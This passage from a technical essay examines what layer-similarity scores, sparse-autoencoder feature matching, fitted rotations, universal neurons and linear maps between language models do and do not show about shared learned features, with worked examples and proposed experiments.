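Wolfram and Schein find low affinity scores between the models' middle layers. These scores would be high if each model became completely uncertain and treated all upper-level symbols as equally likely, which is how the theory already describes models with too little training data. The upper-level part of the activation would then be the same for every string, and the strings would differ only in the lower-level beliefs that the middle layers retain. Two models that agree about these beliefs in their early layers should therefore still agree in their middle layers.

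The low scores are easier to explain if each model assigns a definite but arbitrary upper-level structure to strings that have none. Nothing in training on valid sentences would make two models assign the same one. Their middle layers would then group the strings differently, while their late layers could agree again because the prediction depends mostly on the last few characters. If so, the middle layers' activations vary across random strings in ways specific to each model, rather than having little structure.

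One could test this by training two transformers on the same artificial language with different random seeds, then giving both random tokens. If a linear classifier trained on valid sentences confidently predicts different upper-level symbols for the two models, different guesses explain the models' disagreement. If it gives all symbols about equal probability, the models are uncertain and something else must explain the disagreement. The result would only be suggestive for models such as Llama and Gemma, because real language has no fixed tree of this kind and people can often make sense of sentences that break its rules.

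### Instruction prompts and fine-tuned models

Changing the type of text, without corrupting it, can also change which layers of two models are similar. Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, the similarity matrix had a strong diagonal at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the late layers of the two versions were much less similar.

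They suggest that late layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning changes most, or that Google may have trained only the late layers. The second explanation is easy to check, because layers before the first retrained one would have identical activations in both models and a score of exactly 1. Either way, instruction tuning has little effect on how the model's late layers group web texts.

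We would expect this if late layers group inputs by the next token the model predicts. After a news article, the base and tuned models predict roughly the same continuation. After an instruction, the tuned model predicts the first word of an answer, while the base model may predict another sentence of instructions. Comparing the two models' predictions for each prompt would show whether late-layer agreement is lowest where the predictions differ most.

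The tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about independently trained models. But it shows that even models this closely related can score high on web text without being similar on other inputs.

### Altered images

Researchers have also compared image networks on altered photographs. In 2023, Camila Kolling and colleagues introduced a measure that scores each image by comparing its similarities to all other images in one network with those in another. They found that networks differing only in their random seed represent perturbed images less similarly than the originals. Davis Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that the ranking of model pairs by similarity changes little when the images come from a shifted distribution. Laure Ciernik and colleagues found that the consistency of such rankings across datasets depends mainly on the training objective.

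These results are compatible because a ranking can stay the same while all the scores fall. Suppose networks A and B have a similarity of 0.8 on clean images, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.5. If blurring reduces these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, every pair is less similar but the ranking is unchanged. The result for training objectives suggests that a ranking that holds for networks trained with one objective may not hold for networks trained with another.

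Stable rankings of image networks are also consistent with the loss of the diagonal on random strings, because the rankings show which models are most alike, while the diagonal shows which layers of two given models are most alike. Two Llama models could remain more similar to each other than to Gemma on random strings even if none of the three pairs had a diagonal. Random strings are also much further from ordinary text than a blurred photograph is from a clear one. Lightly misspelled text would be a closer equivalent. For such text, the tokeniser may matter more than the kind of model, because embedding models differ so much in how they respond to character-level noise.

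Scoring inputs separately would also help with language models. Wolfram and Schein compare random strings only with other random strings, so the neighbours change along with the inputs. One could instead keep the 2,048 web texts as a fixed reference set, add one damaged text at a time, and check whether its ten nearest neighbours among the web texts are the same in two models. Replacing more and more of a clean article's characters would show how much damage makes the agreement disappear at each depth. Every score would have the same chance level because the reference set is fixed.

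## What the scores say about the features models learn

A neighbour score measures whether two layers represent the same inputs as similar to each other. Interpretability researchers would like to conclude that the two models have learned the same features, but that is a stronger claim and takes several further steps to establish.

### From shared neighbours to shared features

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

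1. Two layers agree on the nearest neighbours of many inputs, more often than chance would explain.
2. Inputs are neighbours in a layer because they share properties that the layer encodes.
3. Both layers group the inputs by the same properties.
4. The models learned to encode these properties and did not simply inherit them from the input.
5. Later layers of both models use these properties.
6. These properties make up much of what each layer encodes.

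Therefore, the two models have learned largely the same features.

Agreement beyond chance is well established for ordinary text, and for early and late layers on random strings. This agreement makes it likely that neighbouring inputs share some property that the models encode, because two separately trained models would be unlikely to produce the same arbitrary lists of neighbours.

It is less certain that the property is the same in both, because two different features can group ordinary inputs in much the same way, as the detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies do.

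The fourth premise can fail too, since networks with random weights also place similar inputs close together. Testing the fifth requires an experiment that changes the activations.

The shared endings of random strings show why the last premise matters. Two layers that agree only on the last character reach a score of about 0.46. With 94 possible characters, the last one carries log₂ 94 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, while a string of 100 characters carries about 655 bits. Layers can therefore agree on only 1% of the information and still get a score that would seem high on web text. Both models may well have learned to encode the ending and use it for prediction, so the first five premises could all be true while the conclusion is false.

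### Why a low score does not show that features differ

Two models can also encode the same features and still give an input different neighbours. Suppose both models encode two properties, *a* and *b*, which vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The first model assigns each input the activation (10a, b), and the second assigns (a, 10b). Both encode the same information along the same axes, but an input's neighbours are mostly those with a similar *a* in the first model and a similar *b* in the second.

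With ordinary distance and 2,048 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours in each model fill a narrow ellipse in the plane of *a* and *b*, ten times as long as it is wide. The two ellipses cross at right angles, and their overlap makes up a share of

(4/π) · arctan(1/10) ≈ 0.13

of each. The mutual k-NN score is therefore about 0.13, if we ignore inputs near the edges, although the models have every feature in common.

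Random strings add a further problem, because they may not activate the features that the models share. A feature for German text, for example, probably has nearly the same value for every random string, so it adds nearly the same vector to every activation and does little to distinguish the strings. Two models might share 990 features and each have ten others. If random strings activate only those others, the score could be at chance even though 99% of each model's features match.

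The low scores between middle layers therefore show that the models group random strings differently, but are poor evidence about features for topic, grammar or meaning. One could check this by finding features that match across two models on web text and counting how many respond to random strings at all. If hardly any do, the low scores are not evidence about the matched features.

### Neighbours, directions and use

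People often use "shared features" to mean any of three things. Inputs may have the same neighbours in two layers, the layers may encode the shared information along the same directions (coordinate alignment), or the two models may use that information in the same way. Inputs can have the same neighbours in both layers even if the layers encode the information along different directions.

| Text | Activation in model A | Activation in model B |
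|---|---|---|
| German question | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| German statement | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
| English question | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| English statement | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

Model B's activations are model A's activations rotated by 90 degrees. In both models, each text's nearest neighbour is the other text in the same language.

A linear read-out is a rule that classifies a text from a weighted sum of its coordinates. In model A, the rule "German if the first coordinate is positive" is always right. In model B, the same rule separates statements from questions, so it gets the German question and the English statement wrong and does no better than guessing. If model B's activations were turned by 180 degrees instead, the rule would be wrong for every text. Turning the read-out along with the activations makes it correct again. In the table, the correct rule for model B is "German if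 the second coordinate is positive".

Doshi and colleagues observed this separation when they applied a classifier trained on one artificial language to the other. The classifier never transferred well if no training sentence mixed the languages, even though more data made the neighbours more similar across languages. When a proportion ε of the language-specific branches came from the other language, transfer began at a training set size roughly proportional to 1/ε. The model learns the connection only from the mixed examples, so halving ε roughly doubles the data needed.

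Those experiments concern one model with one set of coordinates. Comparing directions between two separately trained models requires first fitting a map from one model's coordinates to the other's. Shared directions are then stronger evidence of a common layout if the map is less flexible and aligns more features at once. A single rotation that aligns thousands of features would be strong evidence, while a separate map for each feature would show very little.

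### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature activities, most of which are zero for any one token. The decoder stores one direction per feature and rebuilds the activation by multiplying each direction by its feature's activity and adding up the results.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used these features to compare models that share a tokeniser. They matched each feature of one model with the feature of the other whose activity on web text correlated with it most strongly. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or other tokens without content, pairs with no top tokens in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Then they compared the decoder directions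 of the remaining pairs using SVCCA and RSA. Each row of the table was therefore a feature, whereas in other studies each row is an input.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was lower, at 0.195, but still far above the 0.0004 for random pairings. The features are therefore arranged in related ways in the two models, but the distances between them match much less closely than you would expect from the SVCCA score.

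Groups of features with a common theme also matched between models. Between a middle layer of Pythia-70M and one of Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, while shuffling the pairs within the group gave 0.15. The result did not hold for every theme and model. Features for countries matched significantly between the Pythia models, but between an older and a newer Gemma model they scored 0.39 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the difference was not significant.

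The main limitation is that filtering typically kept only about 20% of the pairs. Lan and colleagues chose this subset for its good matches, so the high scores support the claim that some features have similar arrangements, but not that most do. A match in activity also didn't guarantee a match in arrangement, since some sets of pairs had an average activity correlation of around 0.6 but an SVCCA of about 0.03.

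The other 80% of features aren't necessarily specific to one model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The activations were identical, so the autoencoders alone caused the disagreement. Comparisons between models need this baseline, because features from two models can't be expected to match better than features from two autoencoders trained on the same model.

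However, the unmatched features are not pure noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. Autoencoders trained from different seeds often found the same small group of dimensions but divided it into different features.

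Random strings consist almost entirely of rare surface forms, so they may mainly activate the features that autoencoders recover least reliably. If so, feature matching would show poor agreement on random strings even between two autoencoders for the same model. Comparing whole groups of dimensions would be safer for these inputs than comparing single features.

### Carrying an autoencoder from one model to another

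A stricter test applies one model's autoencoder directly to another model's activations. McCann, an independent researcher, did this with nine Pythia-70M models that differ in their random seeds, as McCann (2026) describes in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. The test measures explained variance,

1 − Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − x̄|²,

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a score below 0 is worse than always predicting the average.

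From the second block onwards, explained variance was negative when one seed's autoencoder processed another seed's activations. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two models' activations, using the same method as for Procrustes distance. With the rotation, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. Based on the four-text example, we would expect this result if the models share structure but not axes.

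McCann goes further and argues that the rotation is indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random. Part of the evidence is its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. For a rotation R in *d* dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · trace(R),

and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a random rotation is close to zero. With *d* = 512, the expected distance is √1,024 = 32, and the measured average was 31.99. A test on the rotations' eigenvalues also found no difference from random ones.

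In McCann's accompanying blog post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. This noise has no features, so a high explained variance after rotation could mean only that the rotation lined up the directions in which activations vary most. Checking whether the same features respond to the same tokens would be more informative.

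The experiment also found that decoder directions from different seeds matched with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, before any rotation. Such close matches are hard to reconcile with a random rotation of the whole space, which should rotate the decoder directions too. Among 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2.

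The results on steering raise a similar question. Steering a model means adding a chosen direction to its activations to change its output. On the Pythia models, directions from one seed had the opposite of the intended effect in another. But a random rotation leaves a direction nearly perpendicular to the original, so one would expect weak effects of either sign, not consistent reversals. The paper's abstract lists steering vectors among the things a rotation transfers, whereas the blog post presents better steering after rotation as a prediction.

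The failure of direct transfer is believable and unsurprising. The claim about uniformly random rotations needs independent replication, preferably with larger models. The nine models also share an architecture and training data, which makes a simple rotation more likely to work between them than between Llama and Gemma.

### Individual neurons

Neurons inside an MLP have meaningful axes, so it makes sense to match them without a rotation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with different random seeds on 100 million tokens. For each neuron of one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged these correlations. As a baseline, they repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons with a random matrix that acts roughly like a rotation, and they subtracted this result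 from the first.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this standard. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. They could only speculate about why GPT2-small's share was so much higher.

The universal neurons were mostly inactive but occasionally responded strongly, and they usually had a clear interpretation. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds in medical texts. Their best matches tended to be at similar depths, which fits the diagonal structure on web text, although comparing single neurons is very different from comparing neighbour lists.

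The share of 1 to 5% indicates that models rarely represent the same feature with a single neuron, even when they have the same architecture and were trained on the same data. The models may still have more than 1 to 5% of their features in common, because each model can spread a feature over many neurons in its own way. In the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, features from autoencoders matched far better than neurons did.

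Gurnee and colleagues also tested how the model uses some of these neurons. By changing the neurons' activity, they found that some make the model's predictions more or less certain, and others in effect switch attention heads off. These experiments test a neuron's role within one model, so showing that two models use a feature in the same way requires finding the same effect in both.

Features that look unrelated can be shared too. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that overlaps between seemingly unrelated features in two small models have effects in larger models from other families, though not for every type of feature. Language models judged only 27.7% of 459,229 such feature pairs to be plausibly related.

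### Linear bridges between models

A linear bridge is a matrix that converts one model's activations into another's. To test it, a researcher fits the bridge on general text and trains a classifier on model A's activations, for example to detect sports articles. The researcher then uses the bridge to convert model B's activations for new articles and applies A's classifier to them. The researcher should compare the resulting accuracy with that of guessing and that of a classifier trained directly on model B.

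The bridge has to be fitted on text unrelated to the classification task. If it is fitted on the same labelled articles as the classifier, it may learn the task itself, and its accuracy is then only weak evidence of shared structure in general. Like any regression between layers, it also needs many more texts than the layers have dimensions.

In informal tests on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, classifiers transferred well through bridges between two Llama models, but weakly and inconsistently through bridges between Gemma and Qwen. The tests were small, and the two Llama models share a tokeniser and probably much of their training data. Gabriel and colleagues had more success using linear maps to match texts across architectures, but topic alone is often enough to identify the right text, whereas a sentiment classifier depends on one specific property.

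Two models can therefore have a low neighbour score even when a bridge between them works. In the example with (10a, b) and (a, 10b), a linear map converts one model's activations into the other's without error, although the models share only 13% of their neighbours. The map can recover information that a layer encodes at a small scale, while the neighbour lists depend mostly on the features that contribute most to the distances.

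The result for a single classifier is limited evidence of how much the models share. A yes-or-no classifier depends on only one direction, so the bridge could preserve that direction and scramble all the others. Testing many unrelated properties with the same bridge gives a better idea.

### Similar outputs from different activations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make nearly the same predictions and still have dissimilar activations, even in the last layer. Starting from the outputs therefore doesn't avoid these difficulties.

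Language models assign the next token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation for input x and g(y) is a vector for the token. Earlier theory shows that if two such models have exactly the same output probabilities and their token vectors span the whole space, their final activations are related by an invertible linear map. If the probabilities are only nearly equal, the activations may not be even approximately related in this way.

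An example with four tokens in two dimensions shows why. Suppose the vectors for "cat", "dog", "ship" and "truck" in model A all have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Model B has the same vectors, except that "dog" points west and "ship" points north. In both models, each text's final activation has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct token's vector.

For a text that continues with "cat", both models give "cat" a score of ρ and "truck" a score of 0. Model A gives "dog" 0 and "ship" −ρ, while model B swaps these two scores, so the models rank the wrong tokens differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which is 0 for identical distributions, is 0.13 for ρ = 3. For ρ = 10, both models give "cat" a probability above 0.999, and the divergence is about 0.0005.

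The activations haven't changed, and no linear map can convert one set into the other. In model A, the activations for "cat" and "ship" are opposite, so any linear map keeps them opposite, but in model B they are perpendicular. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation of this kind, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two sets of activations stayed at or below 0.001.

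The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gave a partial example. The activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one model and between those for cars and horses in another. The two models' test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between their predictions was above 1.1, so the models were similar in performance more than in outputs. Their final activations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for all classes to have suitable neighbours.

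Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions that accounts for differences in the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens. If two models are close enough by that distance, their final activations must be similar up to a linear map. The relative probabilities of tokens that a model almost never predicts therefore matter for whether its final activations are similar to another model's, although they hardly affect its performance.

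The result means that similar predictions alone do not guarantee the same overall arrangement of final activations. Neighbour scores could still be high, because the construction can move all texts with the same likely token together. Late layers that agree on random strings could therefore have the same groups of strings, but with the groups arranged in unrelated ways. The theory covers only the activations from which the model computes its output, so it does not apply to the middle layers.

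### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Even a convincing match between two interpretable features may not reflect anything the models learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features per autoencoder and measured how well each description predicted which tokens activated the feature.

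Trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings, particularly among the larger models. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every occurrence of a token, the scores fell almost to chance, so the similarity wasn't because every description passed the test. A random network that receives the same vector each time a token occurs evidently preserves enough of it for an autoencoder to find features such as "responds to this token".

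Features in trained models responded to more distinct tokens in later layers than in earlier ones, while features in random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The range of tokens is only a rough measure of abstraction, but it showed a difference between trained and random networks that the interpretability scores did not.

Two untrained models with the same tokeniser could therefore share many interpretable features. A feature for a string's last token would be among the easiest to find, so agreement on random strings may not be evidence of learning. Matching features between untrained models as well would show how many matches to expect without training.

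### Which test supports which claim

| Test | What a positive result supports | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score above its chance level | The layers group these inputs alike | The property responsible, its direction and its use |
| Features or neurons with matching activity | Both models have units that respond to the same inputs | Their arrangement, and their responses to other inputs |
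| Rotation fitted on separate inputs | The shared information has the same layout after turning | How later layers use it |
| General linear map fitted on separate inputs | One layer's information is linearly recoverable from the other | How strongly each layer encodes it, and how later layers use it |
| Intervention carried through a fitted map | Both models use the property in a similar way | All properties not tested |

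Only the intervention directly tests whether a model uses a feature, and researchers could apply it to the agreement between late layers on random strings. They would first fit a map from a late layer of model A to a late layer of model B on one set of strings. In model A, they would then subtract the average activation for strings ending in "7" from the average for strings ending in "c". They would convert this difference with the map and add it to model B's activations for new strings ending in "7".

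If the two models use the ending in the same way, model B's predictions should shift towards those it makes after "c". The shift should be much larger than for a random direction of the same length, and comparable to the shift from a difference measured in model B itself. If model B's own difference produces this shift and the converted one doesn't, the layers may group strings by the same ending without using it in the same way, or the map may be too inaccurate. Fitting a second map from model B to model A, and applying model A's classifier for "c" and "7" to the mapped activations, would help distinguish these explanations.
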